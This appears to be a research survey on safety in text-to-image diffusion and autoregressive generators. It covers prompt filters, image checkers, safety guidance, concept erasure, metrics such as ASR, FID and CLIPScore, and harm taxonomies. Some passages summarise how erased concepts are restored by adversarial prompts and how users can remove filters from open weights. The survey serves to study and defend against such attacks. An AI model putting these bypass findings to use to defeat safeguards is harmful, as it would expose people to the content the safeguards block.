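# Harmlessness in image generators beyond local filtering: harmful concepts, evaluation, usefulness, detection and guarantees

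## What does it mean for an image generator to be harmless?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, has more than 10 million users, and that Midjourney, a commercial service, has 14.5 million. These generators can produce sexual, violent and hateful images, and people can use even a decent-looking picture to deceive someone. A generator is fully harmless if its images neither show nor enable harm, whatever the prompt.

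Developers mostly try to make image generators harmless with local measures: they filter the prompt, check the finished image, or edit the model to remove one named concept. How much harm these measures can prevent depends a good deal on how the generator makes an image.

### From prompt to picture

A user might give Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photograph of an open abdomen on a table, blood on the gloves, for a surgical textbook". Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Its text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for text, one for images) that learned from captioned web pictures to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Two prompts that share most of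 their words will usually have similar embeddings too.

Next the program fills a small grid of numbers, called the latent space, with random noise. A separate network, the autoencoder, can compress an image into this grid and restore it, and working on the grid takes much less computing than working on a full-size picture. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over images. The seed fixes the noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with another seed. This matters for safety because a prompt that gives harmless images on nine seeds can give a harmful one on the tenth.

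Then comes the denoiser. Over some 25 to 1,000 steps it estimates the noise in the grid and removes part of it. The prompt enters through an operation called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the half-finished image, $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt's embeddings, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The product $QK^{T}$ measures how well each place in the image matches each piece of the prompt, and the softmax turns these scores into weights for mixing the prompt's content into that place. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the clean grid into a picture in a single pass, so a person or an image checker has no finished picture to look at before then.

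Later generators have kept much of this layout. The generator in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) also works in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder and uses frozen text encoders, but it has three of them, two from the CLIP family and one language model.

Training explains why the design has no built-in sense of harm. The training program compresses a captioned image, adds noise $\epsilon$ to it, and penalises the denoiser for the squared error of its estimate:

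$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$ and $\tau(y)$ is the embedded caption. Nothing in this loss refers to harm. The denoiser gets better at whatever the pictures and captions contain, and any notion of harm has to come from the choice of training pictures or from a safeguard that someone adds later.

### Turning up the prompt

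Generators rarely use the denoiser's estimate as it stands. They exaggerate the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. With $c$ for the prompt's embeddings and $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt, the usual form is

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\bigr]$$

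The first term is the unconditional prediction, which is the noise the denoiser would remove without a prompt. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how far to go in that direction. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the prompt has no effect when the weight is 0. Above 1, the result moves past the prediction with the prompt, further from the unconditional one. Suppose that for one number in the grid, the unconditional estimate is 0.2 and the estimate with the prompt is 0.3. A weight of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, well above both estimates.

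Ho and Salimans write the formula above, with $\alpha=1+w$, as $(1+w)$ times the conditional estimate minus $w$ times the unconditional one. One network supplies both estimates, because training sometimes blanks out the condition at random. A high weight makes the pictures sharper and more typical, but also more alike.

The bracket contains a single difference for the whole prompt, with no separate terms for "blood" and "textbook". Safety guidance, which steers an image away from unwanted content during denoising, uses similar arithmetic with the direction reversed. Steering away from gore is therefore liable to steer the image away from features that gore shares with surgery.

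### Three things people mean by "harmless"

With its last two words changed, the prompt becomes "a photograph of an open abdomen on a table, blood on the gloves, for a gore forum". The other fifteen words are the same, and both prompts could produce the same picture.

Someone who calls a generator harmless may mean that its images show nothing harmful. By that standard, if gore is a harmful concept (a kind of content that a safeguard is meant to block), the textbook plate is as bad as the forum picture.

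Or they may mean that its images enable nothing harmful, in which case harmlessness depends on how the images are used. The plate helps a trainee surgeon, while someone may send the forum picture to a person who never wanted to see it. A bloodless picture of a healed scar passes any test for gore, yet its owner could send it to an insurer as proof of an operation that never took place. This is an example of functional visual harm, which is harm from what an image makes possible.

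The third meaning is that the service refuses. A refusal produces no image that could do harm, but a service that refused everything would meet this standard and be useless. Refusing both requests for an abdomen keeps the image from the forum but also leaves the surgeon without an illustration. A safeguard can also make the service less useful without refusing. An altered model might return an abdomen with no blood, which looks safe but teaches the trainee something false.

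Harmlessness covers what images show and what they enable. Refusal is one way to achieve it, but often a blunt one. In the surgical case, a safeguard has little evidence to tell the requests apart. The prompts differ by only two words, and anyone can type "textbook". The resulting images may not differ in any way a safeguard could detect.

### Where a local filter can sit

Local filtering covers any safeguard that judges one prompt or one image at a time, or that edits the model around one named concept. Each stage of the pipeline offers a place for one:

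- Before the text encoder, a filter can block a prompt that matches a list or that a classifier flags, or a language model can rewrite it.
- In the text encoder, developers can retrain the network so that a harmful prompt gets the embeddings of a harmless one.
- In the denoiser, they can change the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept (concept erasure), or leave the weights alone and steer each image as it forms.
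- After the decoder, a safety checker can examine the finished picture and withhold it.

In their survey of attacks and defences, Zhang and colleagues call safeguards that act on the prompt "external" and those that change the model's parameters or features "internal". Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, note that prompt filters and safety checkers work without retraining, so a company can add them to a model it already runs. Wherever it is placed, a local filter has no information about the requester's earlier requests or what happens to the picture afterwards.

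Who can test such a safeguard depends on their access to the model. Wei and colleagues define three levels of access. With black-box access, a person sees only the final images generated from a prompt. Grey-box access adds the denoiser's intermediate outputs, and white-box access adds the parameters, architecture and source code, as is normal for open models. These definitions describe attackers, but they also apply to auditors, regulators and worried customers, who usually have only black-box access to a commercial service. Differences in access also skew the evidence. Every internal safeguard in the survey by Zhang and colleagues was tested on Stable Diffusion, because such work requires access to the model's internals. Outsiders mostly have to guess how well the same methods would work on closed commercial generators.

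### Counting harmful images and refusals

The standard number for a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of a fixed set of test prompts that still yield harmful images:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[J(G(p_i))=1\bigr]$$

The $p_i$ are the $N$ test prompts, $G$ is the defended generator, and $J$ is a judge, typically an image classifier, that returns 1 for a harmful image. Lower values are better. Zhang and colleagues call nearly the same quantity "classification accuracy" on malicious prompts.

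How reliable an ASR is depends on its prompts and its judge. One common test set has 30 handwritten prompts. Another, I2P, has 4,703 prompts written by real users, covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, nudity, shocking images and illegal activity. If 30 independent prompts produce no harmful images, the true rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence), and this bound applies only to prompts of the same sort. The score leaves out any harm that appears in no test prompt or that the judge doesn't recognise.

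Whether a prompt gives a harmful picture also depends on the seed. Suppose a prompt gives one on 5% of seeds. A test with one image per prompt will probably record a success for the defence, but a user who generates twenty images has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful picture (1 − 0.95²⁰). ASR also doesn't measure what the generator has lost, so a model that answered every prompt with a grey square would get the best possible score, zero.

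The refusal rate, the share of prompts that get no image, measures some of that loss. A high rate is good on harmful prompts but indicates over-refusal on harmless ones. For prompt filters, Zhang and colleagues describe a stricter measure, the share of harmless prompts that a filter wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the malicious ones. Even a small share can mean many harmless requests are blocked. If one request in a hundred is malicious and the filter wrongly flags 5% of the rest, then out of 10,000 requests it blocks 95 malicious ones and 495 harmless ones. Refusal rates also miss cases where the generator silently changes the image instead of refusing, as with the bloodless abdomen.

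### Two coarse measures of usefulness

To show that a safer generator still works, researchers usually report FID and CLIPScore. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, for an earlier family of generators. The procedure runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features for each set, and computes

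$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A lower FID means that the network's features for the two sets of images are more similar. The formula doesn't use the prompts, so shuffling a thousand images among their prompts would leave the FID unchanged, even if the surgeon got the beach and the holidaymaker got the abdomen.

Even as a measure of realism, FID has large gaps, because two very different sets of images can share a mean and a covariance. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and optimised 512 small images only to match those two statistics. The resulting images were visual noise, yet their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for real photographs not included in the reference set. Chen, who proposes a rival measure, built these images to defeat FID, and an ordinary defended generator is unlikely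 to produce anything similar by accident. But the experiment shows that a good FID doesn't guarantee realistic images. FID also depends on sample size. When Chen compared real images with other real images, the score was about 24 with 2,000 images per set and about 2 with 25,000. And when a generator's FID gets worse after a safety edit, the score doesn't show whether its pictures became less realistic or merely less varied, a limitation that *CADMA* (2026) stresses.

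CLIPScore takes the prompt into account. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues designed it in *CLIPScore* (2021) to grade captions for existing photographs. CLIP turns the image and the text into one vector each, and the score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between them, with negative values set to zero. Researchers working on generators often multiply the cosine by 100 instead, as in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024). Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between zero and about 0.4, so a respectable generator can score in the twenties on that scale.

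The score is decent at detecting a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on FOIL, a dataset in which Shekhar and colleagues had swapped one noun in each correct caption for a wrong one ("bicycle" for "motorcycle"), and the score was higher for the true caption 87% of the time. It is weaker at detecting wrong attributes or relations between objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that each of CLIP's two vectors encodes which attribute belongs to which object, but that the comparison between image and text loses this information. *BindCLIP* (2026) adds that the single score need not preserve who does what to whom, or what lies above what. Bloody gloves and a clean table may therefore score much like clean gloves and a bloody table. Since Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP encoder to process prompts,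 the grader and the generator may well share some of these weaknesses.

These gaps matter because safety papers rely on FID and CLIPScore. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) retested several defended models with TIFA, which checks each image for the objects, counts, attributes and relations in its prompt. It found substantial losses where those two scores had shown little or none.

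### What local filtering leaves open

Every local filter depends on a list of harms chosen in advance, and people will keep requesting things the list doesn't cover. Even with a complete list, it would be unclear what to measure, since a low attack success rate (ASR) on past prompts is weak evidence of safety on new prompts or with other random seeds. Safety measures may also make a generator less useful to people such as surgeons, because a filter may not be able to block a harmful picture meant for a forum without also blocking a medical textbook illustration. Most people with a stake in the answer see only prompts and images, so it matters what an outsider can detect without access to the model's weights. The hardest requirement to meet is a guarantee, because a test can show that no harmful image appeared, but someone responsible for a public service will also want to know how likely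 one is to appear in the future.

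## How do current defences block or remove a harmful concept?

Today's prompt filters, image checkers, guidance methods and erasure methods mostly grew out of a few designs from 2022 to 2024. They all need someone to identify the harmful concept in advance, in words or example pictures. They differ in where they use that information, which affects how well each works and whether two work together.

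### Checking the prompt and the picture

The simplest filter searches the prompt for forbidden words, and a user can often get past it by rephrasing. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept the list of forbidden concepts but compared meanings instead of spellings. For each listed concept $c$, a small network on top of the generator's text encoder produces a vector $h_c$ for the concept and a vector $h_{p,c}$ for the prompt as it relates to that concept. The prompt passes only if

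$$D_{\cos}(h_c,\,h_{p,c})\ \ge\ \gamma\quad\text{for every } c \text{ on the list}$$

where $D_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors) and $\gamma$ is a threshold that the developer sets. A single close match blocks the prompt.

The filter is trained on pairs of prompts. A language model writes a harmful prompt about a concept, such as "a man gets murdered", and then a harmless version, such as "a man gets kissed". Training pulls the harmful prompt towards the concept's vector and pushes the harmless one away. Without the harmless versions, the filter was much worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts when synonyms replaced the listed words. Its score fell from 0.914 to 0.607, where 0.5 is chance.

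Latent Guard classified 83% of prompts correctly in the synonym test, against 55% for a plain word list, and took about a millisecond to check each prompt against 578 concepts. It did nearly as well on 145 concepts it had not been trained on. But those concepts were on the list it checked prompts against during the test, so the result shows only that a developer can add a concept without retraining. When Liu and colleagues shortened the list, accuracy on an outside set of prompts fell from 79% with the full list to 60% with half of it and 55% with a tenth, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

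An image checker applies a similar rule to the finished picture. It computes a score $s_k(x)$ for each kind of content it knows and withholds the picture $x$ if

$$s_k(x)>\tau_k\quad\text{for any } k$$

with $\tau_k$ the threshold for that kind. Two such classifiers recur throughout this literature, often as judges of other defences: NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which flags inappropriate images more broadly. A checker can catch harm that the prompt gave no hint of. This matters because, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) showed, Stable Diffusion sometimes produces inappropriate images from prompts that don't mention anything of the kind. The price is a full generation for every picture that the checker then throws away. It also misses whatever lies outside its categories: NudeNet would pass a severed hand or a forged passport.

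### Steering the picture as it forms

*Safe Latent Diffusion* also introduced the best-known form of safety guidance, usually shortened to SLD. It takes ordinary classifier-free guidance and subtracts a second term. In the notation used so far, the version that Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give is

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]-\mu\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_n)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

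Here $c_p$ is the user's prompt, $c_n$ is a written list of unwanted things, and $\mu$ is a scale that adapts to both. Shin and colleagues' list for violence consisted of bleeding, suffering, "with a gun" and horror.

Suppose the denoiser predicts just two numbers, (1, 1) with no prompt and (3, 1) for the harmful concept, so the concept adds 2 to the first number. A user's prompt gives (3, 2). With both weights at 1, SLD returns (3, 2) − (2, 0) = (1, 2), which removes the concept's contribution and keeps the rest of the prompt's. In a real generator, the directions for harmful and harmless concepts overlap, as with gore and surgery, so SLD rarely separates them this cleanly.

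SAFREE, a method that Yoon and colleagues presented in 2025, intervenes earlier, on the prompt's embeddings. It takes the embeddings of the listed unsafe phrases, which together span a subspace, and removes the part of a prompt token that lies in that subspace. If the phrases form the columns of a matrix $C$, the core operation is an orthogonal projection:

$$e'=(I-P)\,e,\qquad P=C\,(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

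If the unsafe subspace were the first axis, a token at (0.8, 0.6) would become (0, 0.6). SAFREE changes only the tokens close to the subspace, then applies ordinary guidance. It assumes that a prompt's harmful content lies in one flat subspace, which may well be too simple. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so an operator can quickly revise the list.

### Erasing a concept from the denoiser

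Concept erasure changes the weights themselves. The reference method is ESD (erased stable diffusion), from 2023, and much later work starts from its training target. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write it as

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e)\ \leftarrow\ \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

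where $c_e$ is the concept to erase, $\theta_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta$ is the model in training, and $\eta$ is the strength. Fine-tuning minimises the squared distance between the left side and the right.

With the same two numbers as before, the prediction is (1, 1) with no prompt and (3, 1) with the concept. At a strength of 1, the bracket is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), and the target is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). The model learns to respond to the concept's name with a prediction as far from the unconditional one as before, but on the opposite side. The second number, which the concept never affected, stays at 1. Guidance then magnifies the reversal. At a weight of 5, the first number is 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 in the original model and 1 − 5 × 2 = −9 in the erased one.

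The loss contains only $c_e$, so the prediction for a synonym or an indirect description changes only to the extent that the network treats it like the erased name. The loss also has no term to protect harmless prompts, which share the same weights. Nothing in the training removes what the model has learned about the concept's appearance, so other embeddings may still lead to the prediction (3, 1).

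There is good evidence that such embeddings exist. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used an attack to alter prompts that had all produced nudity on the original Stable Diffusion. The ESD model still produced nudity for 73% of the altered prompts. In their survey of the field, Zhang and colleagues also report that safeguards generally cope fairly well with prompts that contain explicit words, but less well with prompts that avoid them.

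Fine-tuning is slow, and closed-form editing replaces it with one calculation. UCE (unified concept editing), from 2024, works on the matrices in cross-attention that turn the prompt's embeddings into the keys $K$ and values $V$. For every embedding $c_i$ to erase, the developer chooses a replacement output $v_i$, for instance the old output for a harmless word. For every embedding $c_j$ to keep, the output should stay as it was. In its basic form this is a least-squares problem:

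$$\min_W\ \sum_{i}\lVert Wc_i-v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the new matrix directly:

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_i v_ic_i^{T}+\sum_j W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{T}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_j c_jc_j^{T}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

UCE therefore depends on two lists, one of concepts to remove and one of concepts to protect. A follow-up, RECE, adds adversarial training so that the edit also covers disguised forms of a removed concept.

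### Retraining the text encoder

Safe-CLIP, from 2024, leaves the denoiser alone and retrains the text encoder on pairs of prompts, one harmful and one cleaned up. Training moves the harmful prompt's embedding towards that of its partner. DES, from 2025, likewise shifts unsafe embeddings into safe regions and trains the encoder to reproduce the old embeddings for safe prompts. The details of the two losses differ, but reduced to essentials the aim is

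$$\min_{E'}\ \sum_i\lVert E'(u_i)-E(s_i)\rVert^2+\rho\sum_i\lVert E'(s_i)-E(s_i)\rVert^2$$

with $E$ the old encoder, $E'$ the new one, $u_i$ a harmful prompt, $s_i$ its safe counterpart and $\rho$ the weight on leaving safe prompts unchanged.

A newer method separates the place it edits from the place it measures. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, relied on earlier work that had traced visual attributes to the encoder's first block. Editing that block by its own output did suppress nudity, but it damaged unrelated images, apparently because early layers hold fragments that many concepts share. Their method, HiRM, still changes only the first block but computes the loss on the output of the last, where the full meaning of the prompt has come together:

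$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-a\,r_t\rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the final vector for token $t$, $a$ sets the strength, and $r_t$ is either a random direction or the vector for a safer meaning, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". A list of nine terms was the entire definition of nudity.

AdvUnlearn, the method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed, is the main attempt to build attacks into erasure itself. Each training step has two parts. An inner search looks for the altered prompt $c^*$ that currently does most to bring the erased concept back. An outer step then applies the ESD loss to $c^*$ and adds a penalty for changes to ordinary prompts:

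$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c)\rVert^2$$

The $\tilde c$ come from 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object, after a language model has removed any that relate to the erased concept. The penalty was needed to limit the loss of image quality. Without it, adversarial training cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 73% to 43% but worsened FID from 18.2 to 26.5. With it, FID recovered to 19.9, but the ASR rose to 65%.

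Training the text encoder instead of the denoiser gave the larger gain, reducing the ASR to 21% with an FID of 19.3, but it also made the generator less useful in ways that FID barely reflects. An attack that worked directly on embeddings, without needing real words, still succeeded 39% of the time. The trained encoder also lowered the ASR in other generators, from 96% to 16% on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only from 90% to 61% on the more distantly related DreamShaper.

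### Who can install a defence, and who can remove it

| Defence | Access it needs | Who can switch it off | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Text encoder | Whoever runs the generator | A list of concept names, open to change at any time |
| Image checker | Finished pictures | Whoever runs the generator | The categories in its training data |
| SLD | Denoiser's predictions at each step | Whoever runs the generator | A written list of unwanted content |
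| SAFREE | Prompt embeddings | Whoever runs the generator | A written list of unsafe phrases |
| ESD | Denoiser's weights | Anyone who can load other weights | One named concept |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | Anyone who can load other weights | Concepts to remove and concepts to keep |
| Safe-CLIP, DES, HiRM | Text encoder's weights | Anyone who can load another encoder | Pairs of prompts or a list of terms |
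| AdvUnlearn | Weights of the whole generator during training | Anyone who can load another encoder | One named concept and a set of harmless prompts |

On a hosted service, the company runs the generator, and its customers can't switch off the defences. Users who download a model run it themselves, so they can leave out a filter, a checker or a guidance term. Erasure is harder to remove because the defence is part of the downloaded file. But that protection is weak for Stable Diffusion, because its original weights are already public. If the defence is an encoder that anyone can plug into another model, anyone can also remove it.

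### Generators that predict tokens

Some newer generators are autoregressive. Instead of denoising, they predict one visual token after another, the way a language model predicts text. Each token is an entry in a codebook, a fixed table of vectors that represent small visual patterns, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into an image.

Prompt filters and image checkers should carry over to autoregressive generators, because these defences need only the prompt or the image. Methods that act on a denoiser's predictions don't apply, because these generators have no denoiser. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) attributes the poor generalisation of diffusion defences to the mismatch between continuous and discrete representations, and applies the idea of an unsafe subspace to the codebook.

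The procedure uses a model that can both draw images and interpret them. The model generates pictures from risky prompts, judges which ones are harmful, and rewrites those prompts into safe versions. The average difference between the codebook vectors for the harmful and the safe versions yields a matrix, and its main directions $V_k$ define the harmful subspace. Subtracting that subspace from the codebook $W$ gives

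$$W'=W\,(I-\lambda V_kV_k^{T})$$

with $\lambda$ the strength of the removal. This step hurts the pictures. On harmless prompts CLIPScore dropped from 30.5 to 26.1. Fine-tuning on safe images, with changes restricted to directions outside the harmful subspace, brought it back to 30.2, and the whole cycle then starts again. The gains level off after about three rounds.

On the I2P prompts, with the small model Janus-Pro 1B, the share of flagged images fell from 12% to 4% for sexual content, from 39% to 21% for violence and from 53% to 32% for shocking images. The method is therefore only partly effective, and in relative terms it works best on sexual content. It may work less well on the other categories because a codebook entry describes a small patch, and the same red patch could belong to a tomato or a wound. The method also relies on the model's own judgement of what counts as harmful,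 which the paper acknowledges as a weakness.

### Do defences add up?

Guidance leaves a model's weights alone and erasure changes them, so the two can be combined. Shin and colleagues at KAIST tried this on models erased with DUO, a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of safe and unsafe images. They prepared four versions, from heavily to lightly erased, and added SLD or SAFREE to each.

The nudity test used 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a public set of attack prompts. One of the more heavily erased versions of the model produced 88 clean images on its own. Adding SLD raised that to 89, while adding SAFREE lowered it to 80. On the next less heavily erased version, SLD made no difference and SAFREE reduced the number of clean images by three.

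The results for violence are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. On the most heavily erased version, both kinds of guidance lowered the share of safe images, from 61% to 56% with SLD and 54% with SAFREE. On the most lightly erased version, they raised it from 19% to 58% and 57%, respectively. Guidance seems to stop helping at roughly the point where erasure itself starts to work.

Shin and colleagues explain that the erased model has been trained to ignore the words on the guidance list. The two-number example shows how adding SLD could even be counterproductive. After ESD, the prediction for the concept's name is (−1, 1), so SLD subtracts (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−2, 0). This adds 2 to the first number, which is the original concept's direction. The example is only an illustration, because DUO doesn't train towards ESD's target and SLD's scale adapts to the prompt, but it shows that the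 formula relies on the model still associating the word with the concept.

Their repair replaces the written list with an embedding, recovered from harmful images, that still represents the concept in the erased model. With this embedding, at least 94% of images in the nudity test were clean on every version, including the lightest, where SLD with its ordinary list had reached 48%. However, the images also differed more from the original model's output. The repair needs white-box access, a collection of harmful images and about 15 minutes of computing for each erased model, although an embedding from one DUO version worked well on the others.

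In other cases, adding a second defence does help. Lee and colleagues took three versions of Flux, a recent open generator, each with a denoiser edited by a different erasure method, and replaced the text encoder with their HiRM encoder. Across five sets of prompts, nudity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On one Ring-A-Bell set, it fell from 41% to 13% for the ESD version. The encoder changes the input before it reaches the denoiser, so its effect doesn't depend on how the denoiser responds to a forbidden word. Combining defences against different concepts worked less well. When they paired their nudity encoder with a denoiser from which 50 celebrities had been erased, accuracy on the people it was meant to keep fell from 88% to 79%.

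Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, went further and treated the generator and its defences as one sealed box. Their method needs only black-box access. It starts from 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures that the defended system itself has produced and that people have labelled. When a detector flags a new picture, a language model extends the prompt by one token at a time, the system draws a rough picture for each candidate, and the search keeps the four candidates with the highest score:

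$$J=\frac{1-\lambda}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\cos\bigl(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x_i^{+})\bigr)-\frac{\lambda}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\cos\bigl(\phi(\hat x),\phi(x_j^{-})\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder, $\hat x$ is the rough picture, $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ are $R=8$ pictures drawn from each labelled set, and $\lambda=0.5$ balances the two. Twelve rounds require generating 180 rough pictures for every flagged one. The added words occasionally produce something common in the training data, such as the Minions from the animated films. Those pictures are safe but don't quite match what the user asked for.

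Adding DiSCO to any of the tested defences lowered the average attack success rate across four nudity attacks. The rate fell from 41% to 23% with SLD at its strongest setting, from 28% to 13% with SAFREE, from 13% to 4% with RECE and from 12% to 5% with ESD.

These figures probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat. NudeNet both selected the pictures to redo and scored the results, so the ASR could only fall or stay the same, and any nudity that NudeNet missed was neither redone nor counted. An ablation on undefended Stable Diffusion used 340 prompts that had all produced flagged pictures. After the full search, 63% still did so, compared with 73% after adding random words, so most of the improvement came from changing the prompt at all. Within the search, nearly all the benefit came from steering away from unsafe pictures, and steering only towards safe ones did no better than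 adding random words.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the original I2P prompts, without any attack, and used Q16 to flag harmful pictures. The table gives the percentage flagged, first with the defence alone and then with DiSCO added.

| I2P category | ESD | RECE | SAFREE | SLD (strongest setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 15.3 → 5.4 | 18.9 → 8.4 | 14.0 → 4.3 | 4.3 → 0.6 |
| Violence | 39.0 → 22.5 | 40.1 → 24.2 | 34.9 → 18.4 | 14.6 → 6.0 |
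| Hate | 31.2 → 13.0 | 35.9 → 13.0 | 23.8 → 6.9 | 10.4 → 1.7 |
| Harassment | 29.3 → 12.1 | 31.2 → 14.9 | 23.2 → 10.1 | 10.1 → 3.4 |
| Self-harm | 32.1 → 17.1 | 37.5 → 19.9 | 31.1 → 13.6 | 8.0 → 1.6 |
| Shocking | 44.2 → 21.9 | 50.6 → 29.8 | 43.0 → 18.5 | 15.5 → 6.1 |
| Illegal activity | 31.2 → 13.5 | 34.8 → 18.3 | 24.7 → 10.1 | 5.9 → 1.9 |
| Average | 31.7 → 15.1 | 35.6 → 18.4 | 27.8 → 11.7 | 9.8 → 3.1 |

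DiSCO helps in all 28 comparisons. Unlike the ordinary guidance list, DiSCO and the KAIST repair rely on evidence of what the particular defended model still produces, which may be why they succeed and the list does not.

How the defences compare depends heavily on the test. SLD did worst of the four under the nudity attacks, but here it leaves the least harm in every category. ESD alone leaves 15.3% for sexual content and 39.0% for violence. SLD probably does better here because its guidance list can name many harms at once, while researchers usually set ESD to erase only nudity.

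Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Under an attack called MMA-Diffusion, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues measured an ASR of 6% for ESD and 32% for RECE. Lee and colleagues, also using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and NudeNet, measured 57% for ESD and 0.4% for RECE, which reverses the ranking. Different versions of the defences, detector thresholds or selections of prompts could explain the difference. Before-and-after figures from a single study are therefore much more reliable than a ranking compiled from several.

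## Can any list of harmful concepts cover what people will ask for?

These defences and their tests rely on lists that contain only the concepts somebody thought to include. An open-world harmful concept is one that was on no list when developers built the safeguard.

Lists of harmful concepts have grown a good deal since 2022, but they still miss harm that arises when a picture combines harmless things, and harm that comes from how someone uses a harmless-looking picture. A list also can't settle cases where people disagree about what is harmful.

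### How the lists grew

I2P, the prompt set released with *Safe Latent Diffusion*, sorts user-written prompts into seven categories. The prompts resemble what people type, but Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticise the set in *T2ISafety* for its lack of quality control. None of the seven categories covers false information, identity documents or the likeness of a real person.

Some later lists divide harms more finely rather than covering more kinds. CoPro, the dataset behind Latent Guard, kept to seven categories but split them into 723 concepts. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents Sage, a dataset with ten categories and 810 concepts. A language model produced the concepts by expanding each category. This method works well for adding instances, but it can't add a kind of harm that falls outside every category.

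T2ISafety is wider. Li and colleagues started from regulation, including the EU's AI Act, and from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, Midjourney and Google. They arranged the material in three domains (fairness, toxicity and privacy), 12 tasks and 44 categories. Eleven of the 44 are demographic attributes, such as "elderly" or "Latino", which serve to measure whether a generator draws some groups more often than others. That leaves 33 categories of harmful content:

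| Domain | Task | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Sexual content | Sexual violence, pornography, harassment, sexual acts |
| Toxicity | Hate | Racism, hate symbols, stereotyping |
| Toxicity | Humiliation | Public shaming, bullying, embarrassment |
| Toxicity | Violence | Physical harm, abuse, bloody content, self-harm, torture |
| Toxicity | Illegal activity | Theft and robbery, drug-related crime, explosion, environmental crime, counterfeiting |
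| Toxicity | Disturbing content | Horror, gross content |
| Privacy | Public figures | Politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs, intellectuals |
| Privacy | Identity documents | Civic, employment, financial, educational and membership IDs |
| Privacy | Intellectual property | Copyright infringement, trademark infringement |

Nearly all of these categories describe what a picture shows. The surgeon's illustration would presumably count as bloody content, but the picture of a healed scar that someone sends to an insurer would fit none.

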